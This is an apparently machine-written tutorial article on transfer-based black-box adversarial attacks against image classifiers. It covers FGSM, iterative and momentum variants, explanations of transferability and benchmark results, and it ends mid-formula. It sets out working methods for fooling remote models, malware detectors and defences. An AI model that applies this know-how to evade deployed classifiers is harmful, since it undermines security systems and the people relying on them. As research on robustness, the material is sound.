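# Transfer-based black-box attacks on image classifiers

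## The setting: surrogate, target and perturbation budget

A transfer attack is a way to make an image classifier give wrong answers without access to its internals. The attacker slightly alters the pixels of an ordinary photograph until a model on their own computer mislabels it, then submits the altered photograph to somebody else's model, which often mislabels it too. Researchers call the attacker's model the surrogate and the unseen model the target, though some papers call them the "substitute" and the "victim".

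An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, usually by scoring every label. Modern classifiers are neural networks, and two families dominate. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the image. Its early layers respond to edges and textures in small areas, and its later layers combine these into larger shapes. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses an operation called attention to combine information from all the patches at once. Both can learn the same task from the same photographs, but they process images differently, and an attack built on a CNN is less likely to fool a transformer than to fool another CNN.

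An adversarial example is an altered image that a classifier gets wrong although a person sees no relevant change. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a network that correctly labels a picture "panda" but gives a different label to a copy that looks identical to a person.

"Slightly" needs a number, and the number is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). It caps the change to any single pixel value. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the condition is

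$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where the left-hand side, the max norm, stands for the largest difference found at any pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason for measuring it this way. Digital images commonly store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and so discard any detail finer than 1/255 of the range. A classifier has no good reason to change its answer when every pixel moves by less than that.

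The transfer literature commonly uses ε = 16/255, which is sixteen times that threshold and about 6% of the full range. The storage argument does not justify a budget this large, and 16/255 is best taken as a convention that lets papers compare results. Noise of this size can be visible on smooth areas such as sky, though it rarely changes what a person would call the picture. The max norm is also a rough guide to visibility. Petrov and Hospedales (2019) pointed out in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* that it gives the same value whether one pixel or every pixel changes by 100.

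An untargeted attack succeeds if the target returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack must make it return the label the attacker chose, which is much harder. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial images that succeed against the target, but papers differ on which images to count in the denominator. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides by all the adversarial images, while *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) divides only by those that had already fooled the surrogate.

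### What the attacker can see, and what the attacker must guess

Attacks differ in how much access to the target they need. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's architecture and weights and can calculate exactly how each pixel affects the output. All other attacks are black-box. Score-based attacks send the target many slightly different images and use the scores it returns to guide the search. Decision-based attacks do the same using only the final label. A transfer attack searches only on the surrogate, without querying the target. Petrov and Hospedales describe the strict form as "one-shot": the attacker gets no feedback and cannot revise the image afterwards. A transfer attack avoids thousands of queries and the risk that somebody notices them, but its success depends on how well the surrogate approximates the target.

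The attacker therefore has to guess several things about the target, the most basic being its task. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) assumed very little knowledge of the target, but the attacker still had to know what kind of input it accepts and what kind of output it gives. The attacker also has to guess the label set. An untargeted attack can work despite some mismatch between the surrogate's labels and the target's, since any wrong answer will do, but a targeted attack needs a label that the target can return.

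The attacker also has to guess the target's preprocessing, which is easy to overlook. Petrov and Hospedales used two CNN families that preprocess images differently. The VGG networks swap the red and blue channels and subtract a constant from each channel, while the Inception networks rescale pixel values from 0–255 to between −1 and 1. Targets may also resize or crop the image, which shifts or blurs a perturbation fitted to particular pixels. Finally, the attacker has to guess the architecture. Papernot and colleagues found that the type, number and size of the substitute's layers had relatively little effect on success, but they compared fairly simple networks, years before vision transformers existed.

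Laboratory tests settle most of these questions in the attacker's favour. Surrogate and target usually share the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and have often been trained on the same pictures, so they differ only in architecture and weights.

### Where the idea came from

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that neural networks have adversarial examples and that these examples transfer between models. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, classifiers with different architectures, or trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassified the same altered image.

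Attacks through a surrogate are about as old, and they began outside image recognition. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) tried to get malicious PDF files past a malware detector. Their "limited knowledge" attacker knows which features the detector uses and what type of classifier it is, but has neither the trained classifier nor its training data. This attacker collects similar data, trains a surrogate on it, and searches for the modified file that the surrogate rates most harmless within a fixed distance of the original. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) reports that attacks using such a surrogate reliably evade the targeted classifier.

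Biggio and colleagues also explained why an attacker should keep changing a sample until the classifier is confidently wrong. A sample that only just crosses the decision boundary fails as soon as the defender adjusts the threshold slightly. This matters more when the boundary belongs to a different model. It helps explain why transfer attacks usually fix a perturbation budget and increase the classifier's error as much as they can within it, while other attacks look for the smallest change that works.

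Papernot and colleagues used a surrogate to attack a neural network hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service. They sent the network chosen images, trained the surrogate on the labels it returned, and built adversarial examples on the surrogate. MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of them. The same approach achieved misclassification rates of 96.19% against a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google. The team called this the first practical demonstration against a remote network by an attacker who knew neither its internals nor its training data. That claim is narrow enough to be compatible with the earlier work on malware. Because the attack queried the target for labels, it was not a transfer attack in the one-shot sense.

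### FGSM and I-FGSM

Nearly every method in this field modifies one of two simple attacks. Both use the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label, and its gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. Training has already adjusted the model's weights to lower the loss, and an attack keeps those weights fixed while adjusting the image to raise the loss.

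Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

$$x^{adv} = \Pi\{\,x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x), y))\,\}$$

Here x is the original image, y its true label, f the surrogate, f(x) the surrogate's output, L the loss and ε the budget. ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and the sign function turns each of its entries into +1, −1 or 0. Π clips the result so that no pixel changes by more than ε; in practice it also keeps every value between 0 and 255. If the loss were linear in the pixels, each pixel would contribute its gradient times its change. With each change capped at ε, the loss would rise most if every pixel moved by the full ε in whichever direction raises it, however small its gradient, which is why the formula uses only the gradient's sign.

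Suppose an image has three pixels with values 120, 250 and 64, the budget is 16, and the gradient is (0.80, 0.02, −0.10) when pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1. The signs are (+1, +1, −1), so FGSM produces 136, 266 and 48. The second value is clipped to the maximum of 255, which leaves 136, 255 and 48. The second pixel moved as far as it could, although its gradient was forty times smaller than the first pixel's. If the loss changes linearly, it rises by (16 × 0.80 + 5 × 0.02 + 16 × 0.10)/255, or about 0.057. This increase is small, but a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values that FGSM can change.

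The straight-line assumption gets worse as the step gets longer. The iterative version, I-FGSM, which Petrov and Hospedales trace to a 2016 paper by Kurakin and colleagues, takes T short steps and recalculates the gradient before each:

$$x^{adv}_{t+1} = \Pi\{\,x^{adv}_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^{adv}_t), y))\,\}, \qquad x^{adv}_0 = x$$

The subscript t counts the steps, the gradient is now the one at the current image, and α is the step size, normally ε/T. With ten steps and a budget of 16, α is 1.6. The first step takes the three pixels to 121.6, 251.6 and 62.4. Suppose the gradient at this new image is (0.50, 0.03, 0.04). The third sign has flipped, and the second step gives 123.2, 253.2 and 64.0, with the third pixel back where it began. If that sign goes on alternating while the other two hold, the attack ends at 136, 255 and 64. FGSM had spent the whole budget on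 the third pixel on the strength of one reading of the gradient, and I-FGSM left it unchanged. (In general the final values are fractions, and the attacker has to round them to save an ordinary image file.)

### A common benchmark

Papers on transfer attacks have used different surrogates, targets and baselines, so their results are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues ran more than 100 published attacks in a single framework. They used 1,000 images from an ImageNet-compatible set, resized to 224 by 224 pixels, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Untargeted attacks took ten steps of 1.6/255, and targeted attacks took 300 steps. They generated the adversarial images on ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, unless a method required a different surrogate.

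They then measured success on eight standard models. Four are CNNs (ResNet-50 itself, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four they class as vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). Five defences complete the set:

- AT is adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples made against it.
- HGD places a denoising network in front of the classifier.
- RS, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes the most common answer.
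- NRP is a network trained to strip perturbations out of an image.
- DiffPure adds noise to the image and then cleans it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that works by removing noise in small steps.

The success rates for the two basic attacks, in per cent, are as follows.

| Model | Type | FGSM | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | CNN | 49.2 | 99.6 |
| VGG-16 | CNN | 54.6 | 36.5 |
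| MobileNet-v2 | CNN | 48.2 | 33.6 |
| Inception-v3 | CNN | 32.8 | 17.7 |
| ViT | Transformer | 11.9 | 7.5 |
| PiT | Transformer | 14.1 | 11.7 |
| Visformer | Transformer | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Swin | Transformer | 19.4 | 15.7 |
| AT | Defence | 40.0 | 39.7 |
| HGD | Defence | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| RS | Defence | 26.8 | 26.2 |
| NRP | Defence | 53.1 | 42.3 |
| DiffPure | Defence | 15.8 | 8.7 |
| Published average | All 13 | 30.3 | 27.7 |
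| Average without the surrogate | 12 targets | 28.7 | 21.7 |

The published average overstates how well attacks transfer because it includes the surrogate, where the attacker has full access and most iterative methods score close to 100%. Without the surrogate, I-FGSM's average drops by six points and FGSM's by less than two, so FGSM's lead grows from 2.6 points to 7. The success rate also counts errors that the target would have made on the clean images, which makes a weak classifier look easier to attack than it is. This may partly explain why FGSM scores higher on VGG-16 than on the surrogate.

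### More optimization, less transfer

I-FGSM fools the surrogate, ResNet-50, on 99.6% of the images, but it fools Inception-v3, one of the targets, on only 17.7%. FGSM, which takes a single step, fools them on 49.2% and 32.8%. Although I-FGSM is the better optimizer, it does worse than FGSM on all twelve targets, with a difference of less than one percentage point on AT and RS.

The choice of denominator barely affects the iterative attack's transfer rate. The attack fooled the surrogate on 996 of 1,000 images, so its Inception-v3 figure would stay at about 17 or 18% under Gu and colleagues' version of the rate. FGSM's figure could rise as high as 67% if all 328 images that Inception-v3 got wrong were among the 492 that had fooled ResNet-50.

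Part of the gap may come from the size of the perturbation. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full 16 levels, while I-FGSM leaves some close to their starting values, as the three-pixel example showed. Petrov and Hospedales warned that one attack can transfer better than another just because it changes the image more. But in their own measurements, FGSM averaged 49% and I-FGSM 48% with changes capped at 10 levels, and I-FGSM led by 70% to 63% at 20 levels. Those averages include the source model, however. Their iterative attack also ran for 100 steps without a cap before they clipped the result, which pushes far more pixels to the limit than ten steps within the budget do.

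Wang and colleagues attribute I-FGSM's poor results to surrogate overfitting, in which the later steps exploit details of ResNet-50 that other models do not share. Most of the later methods try to keep the power of many steps without fitting the image so closely to one model.

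## Why perturbations transfer between models

Surrogate overfitting may explain why many perturbations fail on the target, but it does not explain why any of them work. I-FGSM perturbations computed using only ResNet-50 gradients still fool VGG-16 on more than a third of the images. Researchers have proposed several overlapping explanations, but the simplest form of each conflicts with some evidence.

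### Nearly linear models

Goodfellow and colleagues start from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The gradient of the score is the weights, so an FGSM step changes the score by εmn, where ε is the limit on the change to each pixel, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. This change grows with the number of pixels even when ε stays the same. Neural networks are not linear, but their designers favour components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this exposes networks to the same attack.

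Explaining transfer also requires assuming that models trained for the same task end up with similar gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues expected this because learning algorithms generalize. A linear classifier learns roughly the same weights from different subsets of the data, and they supposed that neural networks resemble such a classifier.

Suppose a surrogate with weights (3, −1, 2, 1) and a target with weights (2, 1, 1, 2) are linear models that score a four-pixel image. To raise the score, the attacker follows the signs of the surrogate's weights, adding ε to the first, third and fourth pixels and subtracting ε from the second. The surrogate's score rises by (3 + 1 + 2 + 1)ε = 7ε, and the target's by (2 − 1 + 1 + 2)ε = 4ε. An attacker with full access to the target would have raised all four pixels by ε and gained 6ε. The 2ε difference comes from the second pixel, which lowered the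 target's score by ε instead of raising it by ε. Both attacks succeed if a rise of 3ε is enough to flip the target's label, but only the direct attack succeeds if the flip requires 5ε.

On a large image, a perturbation can transfer even when the two models' weights have opposite signs for many pixel values. Suppose all weights have the same size m and the signs agree for 55% of the 150,528 values in a benchmark image. The agreements outnumber the disagreements by 10% of the total, so the surrogate's sign step raises the target's score by about 15,000εm. A step with random signs would typically shift the score by only about 390εm, in either direction.

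Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether linear behaviour explains transfer. They made adversarial examples on a maxout network, a neural network built from linear pieces, and gave them to a linear classifier and a shallow RBF network, which responds to an image's distance from learned points. When the linear classifier and the maxout network both got an image wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. The researchers concluded that linear behaviour explains a significant share of transfer, but not all of it.

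*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the strict premise that a network is linear over the whole perturbation. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the output follows one linear formula within a region of possible images and another formula in the next region. If the premise were true, a clean image and its FGSM copy would lie in the same region. They did not, and the formula changed more often along the FGSM direction than along a random one, so the strict premise is false. Neighbouring regions could still have slopes similar enough for the gradient at the clean image to remain a useful guide, which is all that transfer requires.

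### Shared adversarial directions

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) examines how many separate directions lead to an error, assuming that the loss is locally linear. If a perturbation needs only a fraction α of the loss increase from a step straight along the gradient, up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions are good enough. For example, α = 1/5 allows up to 25 directions.

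The first test used two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. On average, 44.28 perpendicular directions per image fooled the surrogate, and 24.87 of these also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89%, so the adversarial images fill a broad region that the two models largely share. The overlap was much smaller for two CNNs, which are more relevant to modern image classifiers. Only 2.24 of 15.18 directions transferred, though random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time.

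Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance between the decision boundaries of two networks. In the adversarial direction, the surrogate's boundary was an average straight-line distance of 1.64 from the image, and the target's boundary was 0.32 from the surrogate's. On these averages, a perturbation that extends about a fifth farther than the surrogate's boundary would also cross the target's. This is the geometric reason for pushing an image until the surrogate is confidently wrong.

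Perturbations transfer partly because of the data. Without using a surrogate model, Tramèr and colleagues shifted images of 3s and 7s along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. This perturbation cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 98.2% to 39% and a CNN's from 99.9% to 76%.

Perturbations do not always transfer between two accurate but fragile models, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with a constructed dataset. They altered two central pixels in images of 3s and 7s so that the pair had the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. A linear classifier cannot use this mark, because neither pixel is informative alone, but a quadratic classifier can multiply the two and identify the digit perfectly. On the unaltered digits, more than 60% of perturbations transferred between the two classifiers. With the mark added, both were still easy to fool, but the perturbation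 that fooled one did not fool the other. The team left open whether any real dataset behaves this way, but the result shows that transfer depends on what the models have learned as well as on the task they share.

### Fragile features that many models learn

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that models share features which predict the label well but which a small perturbation can reverse. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful but non-robust if

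$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] < 0,$$

where 𝔼 is the average over the data and δ ranges over the allowed perturbations. Training rewards accuracy, so a model will use such a feature whether or not a person could notice it. If separately trained models pick up the same ones, a perturbation that reverses them in the surrogate will also reverse them in the target.

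To test this, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed training images until a standard network assigned each to a different class, then labelled the images with that class, so every label looked wrong to a person. They trained new networks only on these images and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The new networks reached 63.3% when the wrong labels were random and 43.7% when each category always received the same wrong label.

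Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a partial alternative explanation, which is that the perturbations also contain faint traces of robust features. In a version of the experiment with random labels, these traces could account for at least 23.5% accuracy out of 88%. Leakage is less likely to explain the version with fixed wrong labels, where the visible content of the images consistently points to the wrong answer.

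Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a mislabelled dataset made with ResNet-50. Adversarial examples from ResNet-50 more often fooled the architectures that learned more from this dataset. The sample is small, but the pattern is what the theory predicts.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) shows that some adversarial examples are specific to a single network. Nakkiran pushed an image toward a wrong label on one network while keeping the correct label on ten others trained from different random starting weights. The perturbations fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8%, compared with 99.6% and 52.1% for an ordinary iterative attack. New networks trained on these images also learned almost nothing useful about the original task, and Ilyas and colleagues replied that this strengthened the link between transfer and shared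 features. The result refutes the idea that all adversarial examples exploit predictive features, but it supports that explanation for the ones that transfer.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how often adversarial perturbations exploit quirks of a single network. They attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and checked how much each successful perturbation changed the average output of four networks that differed only in their random starting weights. At a budget of 3/255, 39.6% of the perturbations changed that output by less than a tenth of the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. The share fell to 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

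This makes the poor transfer of I-FGSM more puzzling, because the common benchmark allows perturbations of up to 16/255. The two experiments use different datasets and image sizes, so their perturbation budgets are not directly comparable. Still, the most likely explanation is that I-FGSM exploits features that ResNet-50 would learn again after retraining but other architectures rely on less.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) showed in synthetic settings that superposition is enough to make a model vulnerable. Superposition means that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts' directions cannot all be perpendicular. With three concepts spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, moving one unit along the first lowers each of the others by half a unit. An attacker can exploit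 this interference. Perturbations would transfer if separate models arranged their concepts similarly, but this would still have to be shown in full-sized image classifiers.

### Gradient size, alignment and variability

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned these ideas into three measurable quantities. Let ∇ℓ be the gradient of the target's loss and θ the angle between it and the surrogate's gradient. If the budget ε limits the straight-line length of the perturbation, the attacker's best linear step follows the surrogate's gradient, and the target's loss rises by approximately

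$$\Delta \ell \approx \epsilon\,\|\nabla \ell\|\cos\theta.$$

The length of the target's input gradient, ‖∇ℓ‖, determines the most that any attacker could gain. Gradient alignment, cos θ, is the fraction of that maximum that a transfer attack achieves. In the four-pixel example, the target's gradient has length √10 ≈ 3.16 and the alignment is 9/√150 ≈ 0.73, so a transfer attack raises the target's score by 2.32ε, compared with 3.16ε for a direct attack.

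The third quantity is the variability of the surrogate's loss, which is the variance of the loss at a given image across surrogates trained on different samples from the same source. If this variance is high, the loss maximum that the attack finds probably depends on the particular training set.

Demontis and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, with separate training images for surrogates and targets. They made a simple and a complex version of each kind, mostly by varying the regularization, a penalty on complicated solutions. The simpler targets had smaller gradients and were harder to attack. The simpler surrogates had steadier losses, and their perturbations transferred better on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the data. Gradient alignment between surrogate and target on clean images correlated with how well a transfer attack worked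 relative to a direct one. The main findings also held in tests on Android malware.

These results do not carry over easily to a comparison of ResNet-50 with a vision transformer. Gradient size and variability are comparable only between models trained with the same algorithm. In the experiment, the logistic classifier with the largest gradients was not the most vulnerable model. The neural networks on the digit task also had only two hidden layers of 50 neurons. Variability mattered less in attacks that corrupt training data, and for one type of surrogate in those attacks, higher variability was associated with better transfer. An attacker also cannot measure alignment with an unseen target, and for a cloud service, even the similarity of two models is ill-defined.

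### Overfitting to the surrogate

The term "surrogate overfitting" is based on an analogy with model training, in which a programmer fits a model's weights to a training set and then checks the model on a test set. In a transfer attack, the pixels correspond to the weights, the surrogate to the training set, and the target to the test set. I-FGSM's near-perfect result on ResNet-50 and weak results on other models resemble a high training score and a poor test score.

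Most of the later methods correspond to a standard remedy for overfitting.

| Method family | Counterpart in training | What it tries to do |
|---|---|---|
| Steadier gradients | A steadier optimizer | Avoid following every local change in the surrogate's loss |
| Transformed inputs | Data augmentation | Find perturbations that survive small changes to the image |
| Feature-level losses | A different training objective | Disrupt internal features that other models may share |
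| Altered surrogates | Changing the training data to remove misleading detail | Reduce the influence of one model's peculiarities |
| Ensembles | More training examples | Fool several models with one image |
| Surrogates from synthetic data | Collecting a substitute training set | Obtain a useful surrogate without the target's data |

Crawford and colleagues provide some evidence for the second row. They applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to adversarial images. Images from an ordinary iterative attack kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Images made with Nakkiran's method, which is designed to prevent transfer, kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% reverted to the correct label.

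Overfitting a perturbation to a surrogate model is only partly analogous to overfitting a classifier to its training data. Training and test examples normally come from the same source, but one ResNet is not a random sample of the models an attacker might face. Adding more ResNets would average out the quirks of each, but not those the whole family shares. Ordinary overfitting also means fitting noise, while a perturbation that fails on a transformer may exploit a real pattern in the data that the transformer doesn't use.

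A transfer attack can even beat a direct attack on the target, because a smoother surrogate may lead the attacker to a better solution. Demontis and colleagues observed this in attacks on training data and noted that others had seen it with adversarial examples. The benchmark compares only the final images of FGSM and I-FGSM. Showing overfitting in the strict sense would require tracking a single attack and finding that its success on the target stalls or falls as the surrogate's loss keeps rising.

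### Flat and sharp maxima

Overfitting has also inspired the hypothesis that an adversarial image transfers better if the surrogate's loss stays high all around it than if the image sits on a narrow peak. Suppose the target's loss surface is a copy of the surrogate's, shifted by a distance d. If the image is at a peak with curvature h, its loss is about ½hd² lower on the target than on the surrogate. For d = 0.5, the drop is about 0.125 when h = 1 and 1.25 when h = 10.

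Crawford and colleagues found evidence for this when they plotted the loss around example images. The surface was much sharper around perturbations that barely affected the other networks than around those that transferred. They also trained a ResNet-50 with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights whose neighbours also give a low loss. At 3/255, the share of perturbations that barely affected the comparison networks fell from 39.6% to 16.2%. The perturbation needed to change the shared features stayed about the same size, so the training seems to have removed quirks without making those features more robust. The training result is indirect support, since the method flattens the loss with respect to the weights and the hypothesis concerns the loss with respect to the pixels.

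Flatness alone cannot make perturbations transfer, however. In the experiment with marked digits, the linear classifier's score had no curvature, yet its perturbations failed on the quadratic classifier. Curvature also depends on how a model scales its outputs. Doubling every score changes the shape of the loss but none of the labels. Flatness may simply accompany features that similar models share. Better results from algorithms that seek flat maxima would not show whether flatness causes transfer, because averaging gradients over nearby images also removes noise from the gradients.

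### Why transfer is asymmetric

Perturbations can transfer well from one model to another but poorly in the reverse direction. Goodfellow and colleagues found that examples made on a standard network fooled an adversarially trained network 19.6% of the time, while examples made on the adversarially trained network fooled the standard one 40.9% of the time.

The angle between two gradients is the same whichever model is the surrogate, so gradient alignment alone cannot explain the difference, though the other two quantities of Demontis and colleagues can. A model with large, irregular gradients is an easy target because small changes to the input move its output a long way, but it is a poor surrogate because the peaks of its loss are an unreliable guide to those of other models. A smoother model tends to be harder to fool and more useful as a surrogate. The sign step adds a smaller asymmetry.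 If the two four-pixel classifiers swap roles, the attack achieves 5ε out of a possible 7ε, or 71%, compared with 67% before.

Architecture affects transfer because it influences which features a model learns. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer between closely related models, such as a small and a larger vision transformer, and attributes it to their similar feature extractors. It also reports that perturbations made on adversarially trained surrogates transfer more broadly. Maps of the pixels behind each prediction suggest that this is because the standard model relied on small, localized areas, while the adversarially trained model relied on more general features.

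The kinds of similarity that help perturbations transfer can depend on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), a study of systems that detect faked images of people, found that a shared backbone, the main feature-extracting network, mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another. The study did not measure gradients, so its results cannot show whether gradient alignment was the cause. According to the paper, a low success rate may reflect a poor match between surrogate and target. This may explain I-FGSM's low success rates on transformers in the common benchmark, where a transformer surrogate might have done much better than ResNet-50.

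## Momentum, Nesterov steps and variance tuning

An attacker with only a ResNet-50 as a surrogate can still improve transfer by changing how the attack uses the gradients. The simplest methods keep I-FGSM's loop of small sign steps but use a steadier gradient: a running sum of past gradients, a gradient computed slightly further along the update direction, or an average of gradients over nearby images.

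### Momentum

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, borrowed a standard trick from neural-network training. Their attack, MI-FGSM, steps along an accumulated gradient g:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x^{adv}_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x^{adv}_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{adv}_{t+1} = \Pi\{\,x^{adv}_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\,\}$$

The sum starts at g₀ = 0, and the decay factor μ sets how much of it carries over to the next step. With μ = 0 the attack is I-FGSM, and with μ = 1 every past gradient counts equally. Dong and colleagues divided each new gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, because the size of the gradient varies widely between steps. This variation doesn't affect I-FGSM, which uses only the sign of each entry, but in a running sum one very large gradient would by itself determine the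 direction in which most pixels change.

If two pixels have normalized gradients of (0.6, 0.4) at the first step and (−0.2, 0.8) at the second, with μ = 1 and steps of 1.6 levels, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both raise the two pixels at the first step. At the second step, I-FGSM follows the signs of (−0.2, 0.8), so the first pixel returns to its original value. MI-FGSM adds the two gradients to get (0.4, 1.2) and raises both pixels again, leaving each 3.2 levels above its original value. With μ below one third, MI-FGSM would also lower the first pixel at the second step.

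Dong and colleagues tried decay factors from 0 to 2 and found that attacks fooled unseen models most often with a factor near 1. Their main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet images that every model classified correctly, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, FGSM fooled the related network Inception-v4 on 28.2% of the images, I-FGSM on 22.8% and MI-FGSM on 48.8%. Momentum helped much less against three models trained on adversarial examples from several networks, which MI-FGSM fooled on 7.8% to 15.2% of the images.

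The team also won the untargeted and targeted attack contests at NIPS 2017 (now NeurIPS). The organizers supplied 5,000 images, set budgets between 4 and 16 levels, and ran every attack against every submitted defence. The winning untargeted entry used MI-FGSM on eight surrogates at once, so its win doesn't isolate the effect of momentum.

A smaller experiment by Dong and colleagues is more informative about surrogate overfitting. They varied the number of steps from one to ten. With more steps, I-FGSM's success on unseen models gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. This comes close to demonstrating overfitting directly, although they ran a separate attack with its own step size for each number of steps, rather than tracking one attack from start to finish.

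Dong and colleagues offered two explanations for the improvement. Successive MI-FGSM perturbations point in more similar directions, which may carry the image past small regions where only the surrogate is wrong. Steadier directions also produce a larger perturbation, as with the first pixel in the example. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because FGSM moves nearly every pixel to the limit and still does worse than MI-FGSM on eleven of the twelve targets in the common benchmark, all except DiffPure.

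### Looking ahead

MI-FGSM measures the gradient at the current image and then takes a step that depends largely on older gradients. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, measured it further along the expected path instead. Their attack, NI-FGSM, adapts a 1983 optimization method by Yurii Nesterov. It replaces the image in the gradient calculation with

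$$x^{nes}_t = x^{adv}_t + \alpha\,\mu\,g_t$$

and leaves the rest of MI-FGSM unchanged. In the two-pixel example, the accumulated gradient after the first step is (0.6, 0.4), so NI-FGSM calculates the second gradient at a point 0.96 and 0.64 levels further on. If the loss starts to fall there, the attack can correct its direction before it arrives.

The scale of g affects the look-ahead but not the sign step. After nine steps with μ = 1, the absolute values in g add up to at most 9. Spread over the 150,528 values of a benchmark image, that gives an average look-ahead of less than a ten-thousandth of a pixel level, so an implementation that follows the printed formula exactly would behave almost like MI-FGSM. Dividing each gradient by the mean of its absolute values instead of their sum makes the look-ahead comparable to an ordinary step and leaves every MI-FGSM step the same.

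NI-FGSM still needs only one gradient per step. In the tests in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (Wang and He, 2021), it raised the success rate of attacks crafted on Inception-v3 against Inception-v4 from 43.6% to 51.7%. Against the three adversarially trained models, it changed the success rate by less than half a percentage point.

### Averaging over neighbours

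Momentum and look-ahead use gradients only from points on or near the attack's own path. Wang and He's attack, VMI-FGSM, also samples the surrounding area. They define the "gradient variance" at an image x as

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x L(f(x + r_i), y) - \nabla_x L(f(x), y),$$

where each rᵢ is random noise. Despite the name, V is a vector, the difference between the average gradient of the neighbours and the gradient at the image itself. VMI-FGSM adds the V from the previous image to the current gradient, normalizes the result and passes it to the momentum sum.

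If both terms came from the same image, that image's gradient would cancel and leave only the neighbours' average. Using V from the previous step gives roughly the same result as long as the gradient changes little between steps.

In the two-pixel example, suppose the neighbours of the original image had an average gradient of (0.9, 0.1), while the original image's gradient was (0.6, 0.4). Then V is the difference, (0.3, −0.3). Adding V to the second gradient, (−0.2, 0.8), gives (0.1, 0.5), so the first pixel's gradient is positive even before momentum is applied.

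Wang and He used 20 neighbours and let the noise change each pixel by up to 1.5 times the budget, or 24 levels. The neighbours may lie outside the budget because only the final image has to stay within it. Each step takes 21 gradient evaluations, one for the image and 20 for its neighbours, so a ten-step attack takes 210, compared with 10 for MI-FGSM. Success rose only slowly beyond 20 neighbours. On standard models it peaked at a noise range of 1.5 times the budget, while on adversarially trained models it was still rising at that range.

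VMI-FGSM's extra computation greatly increased transfer success. For adversarial examples generated on Inception-v3 and tested on Inception-v4, the success rate was 43.6% with MI-FGSM and 71.7% with VMI-FGSM. On one of the adversarially trained models, it rose from 13.1% to 32.8%.

### Searching for flat maxima

Other methods build on the flatness hypothesis and look for images around which the surrogate's loss stays high. Suppose one candidate image has a loss of 5, but a small change can bring it down to 1, while another has a loss of 4 that never drops below 3.5 nearby. I-FGSM prefers the first candidate. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, designed an attack that prefers the second. For an untargeted attack, their method, RAP, solves

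$$\max_{x^{adv}}\ \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \epsilon_n} L(f(x^{adv} + n), y),$$

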